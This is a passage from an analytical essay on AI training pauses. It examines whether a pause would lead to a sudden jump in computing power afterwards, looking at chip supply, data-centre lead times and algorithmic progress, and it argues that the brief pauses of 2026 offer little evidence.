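If spending stayed flat, most of the new chips would be serving customers when the pause ended. A developer that wanted them for training would have to turn paying users away or outbid other companies. Some might do so for a large enough advance, but they would lose revenue until the training run ended.

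The chips might also be spread over too many sites. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. If companies could not train larger models, they would have less reason to concentrate chips at one site. They could later spread a training run over several sites, but would first need fast connections between them.

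Building new data centres would take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project needs. That delay applies mainly to expanding a laboratory's total stock of chips, so a developer could still move chips from other work to training. Still, these obstacles could spread a 15-fold jump over a year or more.

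Better algorithms could add to the jump. If software efficiency kept doubling every year, effective computing power would rise almost 50-fold in five years even with chip spending at its 2022 level. Research on algorithms also needs experiments and money, so a collapse in AI spending would slow it, and a strict pause might forbid some of it. But rapid progress could still follow a pause that stopped chips from accumulating.

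### Why the pauses of 2026 were too short

AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, but only for weeks. At recent growth rates, the world's AI computing power rises by about 12 per cent in six weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 20 per cent in six weeks. A developer that caught up completely after a six-week pause would therefore train a model with 20 per cent more computing power than it would have used before the pause. New models differ from their predecessors in so many other ways that nobody could detect the effect of the pause.

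The pauses provide even less evidence about chip progress. Companies had ordered the chips that arrived in those weeks long before, and foundries were working on processes still years from high-volume production. A chipmaker would not cancel one of those processes because a few customers had stopped some of their training for a month. To learn how a pause affects research, economists would need one that chipmakers expected to last for years, followed by several more years of data on their research budgets and new processes.
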